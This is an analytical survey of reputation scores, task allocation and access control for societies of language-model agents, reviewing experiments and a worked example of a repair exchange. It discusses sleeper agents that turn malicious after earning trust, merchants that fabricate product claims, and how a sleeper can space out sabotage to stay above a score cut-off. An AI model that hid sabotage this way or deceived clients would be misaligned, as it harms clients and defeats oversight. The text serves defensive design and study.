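# Adaptive rules for reputation, task allocation and access control in societies of language-model agents

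## Agent societies, their rules, and four ways a rule can change

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a neural network that predicts text, chooses actions to complete a task. It may call a tool such as a web search or a database, or send a message to a person or another agent. When many agents trade work, share tools and act on the same systems, they need rules for whom to trust (reputation), who gets which task (task allocation) and who may do what (access control). These rules are adaptive if they, or the records they use, change with the agents' behaviour.

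The language model is only one part of an agent program. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) compare language-model agents with the older kind and describe the parts that developers add to the model: a role profile, a memory, a planning routine and a set of tools. The surrounding software sends the model a prompt, the model returns the name of a tool with its arguments, and the software runs the tool and feeds the result back as text. The owner of a classical knowledge base can add a fact or a rule permanently, but doing the same to a language model requires retraining. An instruction in the prompt lasts for one session unless the software supplies it again in the next.

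Behind each agent stands an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and gains or loses by what it does.

### From pipeline to society

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) requires the agents in a society to have individual objectives, which they can pursue even against the interests of other agents or the platform. These objectives can be the same, as when every trader seeks profit. Many multi-agent systems are instead pipelines, such as a planner, an executor and a reviewer that a developer sets up to write code. The paper does not count this as a society because none of the three agents has an objective apart from the finished code.

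Lee and colleagues add three more conditions. First, shared rules must bind the members. Agents that operate on the open internet with no common protocol and no way to settle disputes do not qualify. Second, the agents themselves must make the decisions. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange have rival objectives and strict rules, but they execute strategies that people wrote, and Lee and colleagues regard them as a society of firms. Third, there must be many agents in lasting contact. Two or three agents negotiating a price are too few, and the copies of a chatbot that serves billions of users form no lasting relations with one another.

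Lee and colleagues conclude that no full agent society exists yet by this standard. The nearest candidate in size is Moltbook, a social network for agents, but its public posts do not show how much users steer what their agents write. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, reports that Moltbook has more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 12% were active during the period that one study analysed. Ruan makes a similar distinction between pipelines inside one company, which have a human designer who answers for them, and agents that find each other through open registries. Attacks have already occurred in the second setting. Ruan counts 1,184 malicious packages in one attack on a registry from which agents fetch add-ons.

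For studying rules, it helps to define an agent society more loosely, as a group of many agents with their own objectives that interact repeatedly under shared rules. Some of the relevant experiments do not meet even this definition, because their agents all work for one coordinating program. Their results may not hold for agents with rival operators.

### An exchange for software repairs

An invented example helps distinguish the mechanisms. On an exchange, companies post software faults, agents repair them, and the operators collect the fees. Agent A has worked there for a long time and delivers steady work. Agent B is new and has no record. Agent C is a sleeper, an agent that behaves well until others trust it and then misbehaves. It completes 50 good jobs and then turns bad, for instance by slipping harmful code into its repairs. Most jobs require only a private copy of the client's code,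 but some require write access to a shared code repository, where one bad change reaches every client.

Reputation is a record of an agent's past conduct, often summarized as a score, that others use to decide how to treat that agent. On the exchange, C's reputation shapes what a client who has never dealt with C expects from it.

The allocation rule determines which agent receives which task. If tasks always go to the agent with the highest score, B never gets a first job and so never earns a record. Spreading the work evenly gives A no credit for its long service.

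Access control grants and withholds permissions. A permission allows an agent to perform one kind of action on one kind of resource, so B might be permitted to read the repository but not to write to it. Permission is separate from skill. B may be the best programmer on the exchange and still be an agent that should not write to the shared store on its first day. The literature uses "capability" for both permission and skill, which blurs the distinction.

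Designers often let one record feed several of these decisions. In *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of agents, reputation scales an agent's pay, and a parameter named reputationFloor sets the minimum reputation for access to certain missions. Sharing a record saves effort, but a flaw in it can affect every decision that uses it. After its fiftieth good job, C may have an excellent score, a large share of the work and write access, all based on the same 50 observations.

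### Rules as code and rules as text

Researchers on multi-agent systems wrote rules for such groups long before language models existed. They wrote them as formal code, typically in deontic logic, which has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. Bădică and colleagues give the example of a rule that obliges an agent to pay a fee if it enters a park. A program can check that rule without interpretation. Either monitoring agents watched for violations and imposed fines or exclusion, or the agents punished one another. A designer could prove that certain bad states would never occur as long as everyone obeyed. In *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, Artikis (2010) encoded a protocol for sharing a resource and separated the permission to make a request from the institutional power to make a valid one. An agent without the power could still send the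 request, but the chair ignored it. The agent suffered no penalty because no rule forbade the attempt.

Formal norms were precise, but someone had to translate each one into logic by hand, as *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) notes, and many agents had to know the norms beforehand. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, call that unrealistic for open systems in which norms change. Agents that read natural language don't need the translation, so an operator can write "never touch another client's files" into the prompt. Training and instructions are then supposed to steer the agent away from the act, instead of a monitor fining it afterwards. But there is no longer any proof that the agent will comply, because nobody can look up what a model takes "harm" or "privacy" to cover, as Bădică and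 colleagues point out, and the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions.

Operators also replace the model behind an agent, and agents from different vendors meet. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the model can matter with a 15-day experiment on five simulated worlds of ten agents each. The worlds had the same roles, starting resources and written prohibitions on theft, violence and arson, and differed only in the underlying models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and committed none of the crimes that the platform counted. With Grok 4.1 Fast, violence and arson spread and all ten agents died within four days. The GPT-5-mini world had little crime, but its agents cast no votes and none survived. In the world with a mixture of models, violations made up 0.4% of the Grok-backed agents' actions, compared with 4.6%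 in the all-Grok world.

These figures come from one representative run per world and from cheap models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are no guide to choosing a model. Akkil and colleagues do report that the broad pattern recurred in repeated runs. They compared vendors rather than successive versions of one model, but the same concern applies to versions. If an operator swaps the model behind agent A, A's old record may no longer reflect how A behaves.

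Some rules apply regardless of how the agent reads them. Akkil and colleagues distinguish an instruction in a prompt, which can fail under pressure, from a gate in the software, which blocks a tool call whenever a precondition fails, regardless of the agent's reasoning. A score requirement for write access can be such a gate. These gates are almost unchanged from the older tradition, and they are used alongside rules in plain prose about honest dealing or careful work.

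These rules may need to adapt because the people who write them cannot foresee every situation. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, argue that a designer often cannot anticipate every state that a system and its surroundings may reach, let alone write suitable norms for each. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) adds that the population changes over time. It expects norms written in advance to lose relevance in an open setting and considers revision essential over a long enough lifetime. On the exchange, a score requirement that suited last year's agents may be too lax for this year's, and no entry check can catch C, whose first 50 jobs are good. Whether adaptive rules do better in practice has to be judged from the experiments.

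### Four levels of change

"Adaptive" covers several different things, and a little notation separates them. Write a decision about an agent as

d = R_θ(x),

where x is the agent's record, R is the content of the rule and θ stands for the numbers inside it. For write access on the exchange, x is the agent's score, R is "grant access if the score is at least θ", and θ is 0.80. Let P be the amendment procedure, the rule that fixes who may change θ or R, and how.

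| Level | What changes | On the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Score update | The record x | C's score falls after a faulty repair |
| Parameter change | A number θ inside the rule | The owner raises the requirement from 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Rule change | The content R, or the set of rules | A new rule demands that a second agent review every write |
| Change of the amendment procedure | P | Rule changes, until now the owner's decision, need a vote of the operators |

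Some parameters are less visible than a threshold. A forgetting factor, for example, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies old evidence at each step, so that recent conduct counts for more. Changing this factor alters how fast a score can fall, which is different from changing the score itself.

Rule change has become much easier to build now that rules can be plain text. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulated legal system, a language model reviews the agents' lawsuits at set intervals and may create, modify or remove laws. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) automatically searches for a good constitution, defined as a set of natural-language rules with priorities. Here a controller, a person or program outside the society, changes the rules. Agents can also change the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), each agent receives a prompt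 with the current constitution and a summary of results, and may propose additions, modifications or repeals. In Emergence World a proposal passes with 70% approval, and the Claude agents used that procedure to add 32 articles to their constitution.

The clearest precedent for the fourth level predates language models. Artikis's agents share a resource under an "object" protocol. While doing so, they may start a "meta" protocol, in which they vote on changing the object protocol's rules. They may also start a higher protocol to change how that vote works, and so on with no fixed limit. The last row of the table covers that higher protocol and all those above it.

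### What adaptive systems usually adapt

Many designs labelled adaptive stop at the first level. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) presents a framework for "adaptive and accountable" collaboration in which a coordinating program assigns tasks to agents and a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, stores the results. After each job, the program computes a new reputation and workload for the agent, which change its odds of getting the next assignment. A misbehaving agent can lose most of its work this way. The formulas contain 25 weights and coefficients, plus the length of the window over which the program looks for recent anomalies, but none of these has a time index and the update algorithm changes none of them. The program therefore judges conduct by the same rule in round 150 as in round 1.

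Other designs are similar. The "dynamic" reputation in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) is a moving average of past performance that helps determine task assignment. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) has "adaptive trust updates", which adjust scores based on peer feedback and observed work, while code on the blockchain enforces the penalties. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) is a partial exception because it combines dynamic reputation with a module meant to generate cooperation rules for new tasks. Four designs are too few to represent the field, but they are reason enough to ask which of x, θ, R and P any "adaptive" system changes.

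### Three cases on the exchange

Suppose C has a score of 0.92 and delivers a repair that breaks a client's product. Its score drops to 0.78, below the required 0.80, and C loses write access the same day. The consequence is severe for C, but this is only a score update, because any other agent at 0.78 would also have been refused write access, before or after the incident.

Suppose the owner, alarmed by the damage, raises the requirement to 0.90. Agent A, at 0.86, loses write access without having done anything. This suggests a test that involves holding every agent's record fixed and checking whether any agent's treatment changes. If it does, something other than a score has changed, in this case a parameter. The result is the same if the requirement rises because of a clause the owner wrote months earlier, which adds 0.10 after every serious incident. A still loses access on an unchanged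 record, although nobody made a decision that day and A's operator could have read the clause in advance.

In the last case, the operators vote to abolish the requirement, so B can write to the repository on its first day with no record at all. This is a rule change because the decision no longer depends on the score. Setting the requirement to zero would have given the same access, but the owner could raise it again overnight, whereas restoring a repealed rule means going through the amendment procedure a second time. The vote used that procedure without altering it. If the operators had instead voted to let future changes pass by a simple majority rather than two thirds, that would have been a change at the fourth level. Nobody's access would have changed that day, and the test with frozen records would have detected nothing, because a change at this level can have no visible effect until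 someone uses it.

When a rule is written in prose, its effect also depends on the model that interprets it, which the notation doesn't show. Suppose a language model controls write access to the repository under the instruction "only agents with a good record may write". Upgrading that model could change which agents can write, even if the records, the wording and the amendment procedure stayed the same. In effect, R would have changed without a vote.

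## Reputation scores and how they follow behaviour

A reputation score helps agents choose good partners and deters bad conduct by penalising it. When agent C's score falls on the repair exchange, clients can take their next jobs to agent A, which protects them even if C's behaviour doesn't change. The score deters C only if the prospect of losing jobs influences C or its operator.

### Selection and deterrence

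Selecting agents by reputation requires only that past conduct predict future conduct. Careless, badly prompted and malicious agents all lose work in the same way. The prediction can fail if an agent behaves well at first but is set up to misbehave later, or if its underlying model changes. Selection also comes late, since some client has to receive an agent's first bad repairs before anyone can avoid that agent.

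The threat of losing a good reputation deters agents from refusing to help only if they put enough weight on future payoffs. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the required weight for a donation game. In each round one agent, the donor, can give another agent a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. The two never meet again, and the donor becomes a recipient in the next round with a new partner. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that an agent puts on a payoff one round later. Suppose that donors help only those who have never refused to help. An agent that always helps then loses c now, receives b a round later, loses c again the round after that, and so on, for a total value of (δb − c)/(1 − δ²). An agent that refuses gets nothing from then on, so its total is 0. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if δ ≥ c/b. If c is 1 and b is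 4, δ must be at least 0.25.

If agents know which round is the last, this incentive disappears. They have no reason to help in the last round, so they have no reason to protect their reputations in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Zhu and colleagues ran the game on eight models with δ = 0.99 and five runs per model. In one condition, the recipient could broadcast a comment on the donor's conduct to everyone. Without comments, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, never helped. With comments, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its thinking mode helped in every round, o4-mini in 98% of rounds, and the other two in about 70%. Cooperation generally fell as δ fell, especially among the reasoning models, which mostly refused to help when the game had a known end. Chat models followed the incentives less closely. GPT-4o mini helped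 in 36% of rounds even without comments, when it could gain nothing by helping. Newer models have replaced all eight, but the results suggest that better reasoning makes an agent easier to deter when it will stay on the exchange and harder to deter when it is about to leave.

People behave similarly. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites Cabral and Hortaçsu's 2010 finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave the site. In the paper's simulated market, GPT-4o agents sell to other GPT-4o agents, and only the seller knows a product's true quality before the sale. When public counts of good and bad ratings were the only safeguard, sellers misrepresented quality. Deception fell when sellers could attach a warrant, a deposit that goes to the buyer, less a fee, if a challenge proves the advertisement false. Losing the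 deposit costs a cheat money immediately, so a warrant can deter even an agent that will not trade again.

An agent must also connect its losses with its conduct. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied language-model merchants that write their own product listings. Even when told to be honest, the merchants made up product features in 63–80% of listings under competitive pressure, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues then compared a condition in which complaints lowered a merchant's reputation and sales with one in which its reputation stayed high whatever it wrote. The penalty restrained the merchants through a short note, which the software added to a merchant's prompt each time its score fell, asking it to reconsider what might have lost it sales. A placebo note with the same timing did not explain the effect, and stating the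 reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction. An exchange therefore cannot assume that publishing a score will change how agents act. Some operators will have to build the connection between losses and conduct themselves, and C's operator does not want to.

### Two rules for updating a score

Against a sleeper, then, the main protection is selection, and the damage depends on how quickly the score follows the agent's conduct. The simplest update rule is the exponential moving average, which keeps a single number s. Let y be 1 if a job succeeds and 0 if it fails. After each job,

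s_new = γ · s_old + (1 − γ) · y,

where γ is the forgetting factor. With γ = 0.95, the latest job makes up 5% of the score, and the weight of every older job shrinks by 5% each time a new one arrives. An agent at 0.90 that fails a job drops to 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The rule's memory is roughly 1/(1 − γ) jobs long, which is 20 jobs for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

A moving average does not show how much evidence lies behind it. The Beta score does, because it keeps two counts, a for successes and b for failures:

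a_new = γ · a_old + y

b_new = γ · b_old + ω · (1 − y)

score = a/(a + b)

Here ω is the failure penalty, the number of successes that one failure offsets. The name comes from the Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate given the successes and failures so far. Jøsang and Ismail proposed a reputation system of this kind in 2002. With γ = 1 and ω = 1, the score is an ordinary statistical estimate. Other values make it a rule of thumb that discounts old evidence or gives failures extra weight.

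A new agent such as B can start with a = b = 1, which gives a score of 0.50. With γ = 0.95, one success changes its counts to 1.95 and 0.95 and lifts its score to 0.67. The same success moves an established agent with counts of 18 and 2 only from 0.900 to 0.905. If ω = 1, the total a + b settles at 1/(1 − γ) once an agent has a long record, and the Beta score then moves exactly like the moving average.

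Where does the score settle for an agent that succeeds with probability ρ? On average, each job adds ρ to a and ω(1 − ρ) to b, while forgetting removes a fraction 1 − γ of each count. The counts stop growing when the additions equal the losses:

a = ρ/(1 − γ) and b = ω(1 − ρ)/(1 − γ).

The factor 1 − γ cancels in the ratio, so

steady score = ρ/(ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

The forgetting factor therefore sets how fast the score changes, and the failure penalty its steady value. With ω = 1, the steady score is ρ.

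### How long a sleeper keeps its good name

Suppose that C succeeds in 90% of its jobs until its counts have settled, and then fails every job. With γ = 0.95 and ω = 3, it starts from a = 18 and b = 6, a score of 0.75. The first failure changes the counts to 17.1 and 8.7, and the score to 0.66. The next three bring it to 0.59, 0.53 and 0.48, so the score is below 0.5 after four failures. Other settings give very different delays:

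| Forgetting factor γ | Failure penalty ω | Score before the turn | Failures until the score is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 0.75 | 19 |

In general, the score drops below 0.5 once γⁿ < ω/(ρ(1 + ω)), where n is the number of failures. Without forgetting (γ = 1), the delay grows with the length of the good record. If C begins with a = b = 1, completes 50 perfect jobs and then fails every job, its score takes 51 failures to drop below 0.5 when ω = 1.

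These counts assume that clients recognise each failure immediately. If clients discover harmful code only 20 jobs later, C can complete another 20 bad jobs before its score starts to fall.

The penalty may help catch C early, but it also lowers the scores of honest agents. With ω = 3, an honest agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75, so a client who reads the score as a success rate will underrate it. If that agent fails once from 0.75, it needs eight successes in a row to return to that score when γ = 0.95.

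The penalty also achieves less than it appears to in the table. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a steady success rate of 75% with ω = 3 and 50% with ω = 1. The exchange could therefore keep ω = 1, raise its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75 and catch C after the same four failures. For settled counts and a single cut-off, raising the penalty amounts to raising the cut-off. The penalty makes a difference when a decision depends on how high the score is, for instance if agents receive work in proportion to their scores.

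Faster forgetting does change the speed, at the price of noise. If the outcomes of jobs are independent and ω = 1, the variance of a settled score is

ρ(1 − ρ)(1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

For the honest 90% agent, this gives a standard deviation of 0.02 with γ = 0.99, 0.05 with γ = 0.95 and 0.10 with γ = 0.80. With γ = 0.80, C would fall below 0.5 after three failures, but luck alone would often move an honest agent's score to 0.80 or 1.00.

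An agent that watches its own score can fail some jobs without being caught, whatever the settings. At a cut-off θ, it can fail at a steady rate of up to (1 − θ)/(1 − θ + ωθ) and still keep its score above the cut-off on average. With θ = 0.5 and ω = 3, that is a quarter of its jobs. If C spoils every fifth job under γ = 0.95, its score never falls below 0.54 once the pattern has settled.

Yang and colleagues address a related cost to honest agents, that of mistaken complaints. Their platform cannot verify a merchant's claims and sees only how many buyers complain. Each round, a merchant's reputation r recovers by κ(1 − r) and falls by a penalty. If the penalty is simply c times the complaint rate, an honest merchant that attracts mistaken complaints at rate p settles at 1 − cp/κ. For instance, c = 0.5, p = 0.05 and κ = 0.10 would leave it at 0.75. They replace this flat penalty with

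c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate and τ is a level of complaints that the platform forgives. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty heavier for merchants with a good name, because buyers check the claims of trusted sellers less and report fewer lies. In their simulation, λ is about 3.6, so the same excess of complaints costs a merchant at r = 1 more than four times as much as one at r = 0. This is the opposite of the usual indulgence towards an agent with a long good record, and it would hit C harder at the height of its reputation.

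The formula beat flat penalties in their tests, but it needs a good estimate of the normal rate of mistaken complaints. The platform estimates this rate from the merchants with the fewest complaints, assuming that nearly honest sellers form the largest group. The high fabrication rates in the same study cast doubt on that assumption. Yang and colleagues suggest using an even lower part of the distribution when liars are common, but a platform that cannot verify claims may not know that they are common.

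### Beta scores against sleepers in a coding team

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a Beta score to sleepers, which are coding agents that start to pass on harmful instructions or code when a trigger appears. The agents write and check code together within one system, so they form a pipeline rather than a society of rivals.

A small language model screens every instruction that one agent sends to another. It lets clearly harmless instructions through and refers the rest to a jury of agents with relevant roles and good trust scores. Each juror estimates how risky the instruction is and how confident it is in that estimate. The system weights each juror's vote by multiplying the juror's trust score by its confidence, then blocks or passes the instruction.

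The system then uses the verdict to update the sender's counts. A safe instruction adds to the success count, and an unsafe one adds much more to the failure count. A further weight increases both updates for critical tasks. If the sender's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts all its connections and starts a replacement with the same role and an empty memory.

Li and colleagues tested this on four agent frameworks and five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with five ordinary programming tasks for every attack. The averages show what a record adds to a strict rule:

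| | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The strict rule blocked slightly more attacks, but the team lost almost a fifth of its ordinary tasks because language models often make mistakes that look suspicious. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each exchange without a history, blocked 48.7% of attacks. When Li and colleagues removed only the trust record from DynaTrust, the share of attacks blocked fell by about 5 to 21 percentage points, depending on the framework and model, and false alarms rose. With GPT-4o on the CAMEL framework, for example, blocked attacks fell from 91% to 82% and false alarms rose from 2.2% to 5.4%.

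In a 100-turn run with 20 attacks, the system did not isolate the sleeper until turn 69, when the sleeper's score reached 0.226. The score had dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time. The jury can block individual attacks in the meantime, so the delay is less dangerous than it would be on an exchange where the score is the only safeguard. But the delay is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a single malicious action can cause trust to collapse.

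The formula helps explain the delay. DynaTrust has no forgetting factor, so good conduct never loses its weight, and the longer a sleeper behaves safely, the more unsafe actions it can take before its score falls below 0.3. After 50 safe actions, C has a success count of 51 and a failure count of zero. Even if every unsafe action counted ten times as much as a safe one, C would need 12 unsafe actions to fall that low.

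The attacks in this test were also fairly simple. A small model, Mistral-7B, generated them from a public collection of harmful requests, and fixed triggers set them off. No attacker studied its own score and spaced out its attacks to stay above the threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the jury fails if colluding agents dominate a field of expertise.

### Reputations in words

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents RepuNet, in which language models write and revise reputations without an update formula. Each record identifies the agent, the situation and the agent's role in it. It then gives an opinion in plain language, for instance that James is too self-centred, and a number from −1 to 1 that the model chooses to match the opinion.

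After every encounter, each agent updates its opinion of its partner based on its old opinion and what just happened. It also writes a reputation for itself, describing how it thinks others see it, and then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact. A satisfied or dissatisfied agent may gossip to a third agent. The listener rates the gossip's credibility, considering the speaker's reputation and how much earlier gossip proved unreliable, and revises its own opinion. It can cut an existing link because of gossip but cannot form a link with an agent it has never met.

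Ren and colleagues had 20 GPT-4o mini agents play three games and repeated each game five times. They told some agents to look after themselves and others to care about the group. The first game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and its partner earns nothing. In the second game, agents chose whether to join a voluntary scheme to save electricity, which is inconvenient for each agent but benefits the whole group. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, the money doubled, and the trustee could keep or break its promise about how to divide it.

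The table gives the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment in the last five rounds:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without reputation, with gossip | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Without either | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

According to the paper's text, cooperation fell below 20% when either the reputation component or the whole system was removed, but its table supports this only for the whole system. When only the reputation component was removed, cooperation rates were 26% to 46% and varied widely between runs, by ±34 percentage points in the investment game.

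Reputation made a large difference in all three games. Gossip added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as results varied between runs. Such a small effect is plausible because the 20 agents can meet repeatedly and form their own opinions. In the donation game of Zhu and colleagues, no pair meets twice, so cooperation depends on comments from others, the only source of information. A large exchange with many one-time clients is more like the donation game.

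It is harder to tell whether RepuNet works by selection or by deterrence. Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut off defectors, which is selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, ten agents were told to maximise their own gains and ten to be altruistic, according to the longer version that Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) released under the same title. If all 20 played equally often, a cooperation rate of 0.93 means that at least 86% of the selfish agents' moves were cooperative, which would be deterrence. If defectors lost their partners and played less, selection could explain more of the result. RepuNet also has each agent write down how others see it, and this alone may remind a selfish agent to behave, much like the note in the merchant study. An experiment could test this by keeping the self-reputations but hiding all reputations from potential partners.

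An automatic classifier rated about 90% of the gossip in the electricity game as positive. Ren and colleagues contrast this with people, who they say gossip more readily about bad conduct. However, 85% of agents were taking part in the scheme by the end, so there was little bad conduct to report. The model may also affect the tone of gossip. In the donation game, reasoning models mostly criticised donors who refused to help, while chat models mostly made neutral comments. If agents on the exchange comment as mildly as GPT-4o mini, word of C's first bad repairs may spread slowly.

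The longer version also repeats the prisoner's dilemma with two other models. Cooperation was 0.95 with RepuNet and 0.10 without it on Qwen3 plus, and 0.95 against 0.25 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models date from 2025, the same research group ran the tests, and there appears to be no independent replication. Ren and colleagues also did not add any agents designed to lie strategically or to build up a good name and then exploit it, so the experiments did not test RepuNet's credibility ratings against the agents they are meant to stop.

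The closest newer test is a donation game by Zhu and colleagues, who object that RepuNet starts with altruists in the population and so make every agent self-interested. They also add two attackers who always defect, praise each other and slander the rest. On most models, the other agents still earned more than the attackers. But unlike RepuNet's agents, theirs read a public log of comments and do not cut links, so the result supports reputation in general, not RepuNet specifically.

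### Words or numbers

A verbal record can explain why a job failed. A Beta score with a fixed penalty counts "delivered two days late" and "hid a back door in the repair" as equal failures, but a client should react to them very differently. Words can also convey what counts as good conduct. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing the free comments with a single 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two values, and even when they did, several models cooperated less than with comments. This is evidence that words work better than a one-bit signal, but the test did not compare them with a numerical score built up over many jobs.

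Numerical scores are useful because people can predict and check them. The owner of the exchange can calculate that C will fall below 0.5 after 12 failures, and A's operator can recompute A's score and dispute an error. They can't do this with RepuNet, because the model sets the weight of an old opinion each time. RepuNet's forgetting factor is hidden in the model and may change when the operator upgrades the model.

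Verbal opinions also tend to be private, so they can diverge. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2018 that some well-known rules for reputation-based cooperation become unstable when this happens. Suppose A refuses to work with C because A knows about the back door. B, which has heard only good things about C, may mistake the refusal for bad conduct and lower its opinion of A. Others who trust B may then avoid A as well. A single public score prevents this disagreement, but any mistake in the score is then shared by everyone.

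An exchange can use both a numerical score for automatic decisions and written reasons for clients and appeals. The reasons could also determine the size of the penalty, so that a back door lowers the score far more than a late delivery does. A language model would then have to classify each failure, and its errors would affect the score.

### One score or several

An agent may do some tasks better than others. Suppose that A succeeds in 95% of interface repairs but only 60% of database migrations, and that nine out of ten of its jobs are interface repairs. Its overall success rate is 91.5%, but a client who needs a migration can learn very little from that figure. Ren and colleagues record the situation and role with each reputation because reputation depends on context. They cite REGRET, a reputation model that Sabater and Sierra published in 2001, for this point and illustrate it with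 someone who is a good parent but not a good colleague.

More recent designs adopt the idea without showing how well it works. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* proposes a context-aware profile that combines completion rate, timeliness, contributed resources and the consistency of an agent's reports. Bayesian updating adds new evidence, and old evidence loses weight over time. The paper gives no formula for this, and its experiments measure attack detection and processing time instead of the quality of the reputations.

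Keeping a separate score for each kind of job leaves less evidence behind each score. Suppose the exchange keeps scores for five kinds of job, with γ = 0.95 and ω = 1. If C starts failing at all five, it takes 12 failures of each kind, or 60 in total, to bring every score below 0.5, compared with 12 for a single score. An agent with years of good service also has no record for a new kind of job.

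One remedy is to start each specialised score from the overall one. A's score for migrations could begin as if A had already done five of them at its overall success rate of 91.5%. If A then succeeds in six of ten real migrations, its score is (4.575 + 6)/15, or about 0.71, assuming no forgetting and ω = 1. Further migrations at the same success rate would move the score towards 0.60.

Another option is to score skill and honesty separately. A's trouble with databases is weak evidence about its interface repairs, but a back door in one of C's repairs is a reason to distrust everything C delivers. The exchange could keep a skill score for each kind of job and a single misconduct score with slower forgetting and a heavier penalty. This would protect A from being shut out for honest mistakes and would count C's sabotage against it in every kind of work. However, someone would have to tell sabotage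 from mistakes, which is difficult when C can disguise its sabotage as a mistake.

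## Identity, false feedback and manipulated records

Every formula for updating a score works only if the exchange can identify whose score to change and the feedback is true. C's operator can undermine both conditions by opening a new account when C's score collapses and by running ten more agents that praise C and complain about A. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layered infrastructure for agents with different operators. Identity is in the lowest layer, and enforcement is in the highest, which relies on all the layers beneath it.

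### What a record belongs to

The exchange could attach a record to an agent's account, its model version, its prompt and tools, or its operator. The table shows what happens when an operator replaces the model behind an account, runs a thousand copies of an agent, or sells the account.

| Record belongs to | Model replaced | A thousand copies | Account sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The old score stays, even if the new model behaves differently | Each account has its own score | The buyer gets the score |
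| Model version | A new record starts | All copies share a score with every other agent on that model | The score stays the same, even if the buyer changes the prompt |
| Prompt and tools | The old score stays, even if the new model behaves differently | All copies share a score | The score stays until the buyer edits the prompt or tools |
| Operator | The score stays, and the operator answers for the new model | All copies share a score | The seller keeps the score, and the buyer's own score applies |

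Accounts are the easiest to track, but an account name does not show whether the agent's model has changed. In *ERC-8004*, a forum thread about a standard for agent registries, a developer objected that an agent's signature under the standard does not include its language model. The differences between models in Emergence World suggest that this omission matters.

If the record is attached to the model version, and A and C use the same model, C's sabotage lowers A's score. C's operator could erase a bad score by changing a sentence in the prompt if the record were tied to the prompt and tools instead, unless the exchange could inspect prompts and decide which edits are trivial.

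The operator is the best choice in all three cases if the exchange can identify it, but its careful agents would still be penalized for its careless ones. One solution is to use the split between skill and honesty, attaching misconduct to the operator and skill to the combination of model, prompt and tools. After an upgrade, the exchange could keep A's skill score but give less weight to the evidence behind it. If A has counts of 18 and 2, dividing both by four leaves its score at 0.90. With γ = 0.95 and ω = 1, the next failure would then lower the score to 0.74 instead of 0.855, so the exchange would notice a worse model sooner.

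Allowing accounts to be sold could ease the last-round problem. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites a model by Tadelis in which the chance to sell a good name gives its owner a reason to behave well until the end. But it would also let C's operator buy a trusted account instead of completing 50 good jobs.

### Many false identities

A thousand copies of an honest agent can harmlessly do a thousand repairs. They become a danger when they all rate C, for instance, and clients mistake them for independent parties. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named this use of many false identities and proved that, without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

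An exchange might make every new account solve a computing puzzle. If an attacker has 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant, it can still pass as 1,000 participants. If accounts can solve the puzzle at different times, even a weak machine can create an unlimited number of them. The exchange cannot simply make the puzzle harder, because honest newcomers with little computing power must also be able to solve it.

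Vouching has a similar weakness. Suppose the exchange admits any account that five existing accounts recommend. An attacker who controls five accounts can then use them to get any number of others admitted.

The remaining option is certification. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says that a certifier has to check manually or in person that each entity has only one identity, and has to find and revoke stolen identities. An established company can absorb the cost and delay more easily than a developer offering one small agent. The certificate would also have to go to the operator, since anyone can copy an agent.

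### Abandoning a bad name

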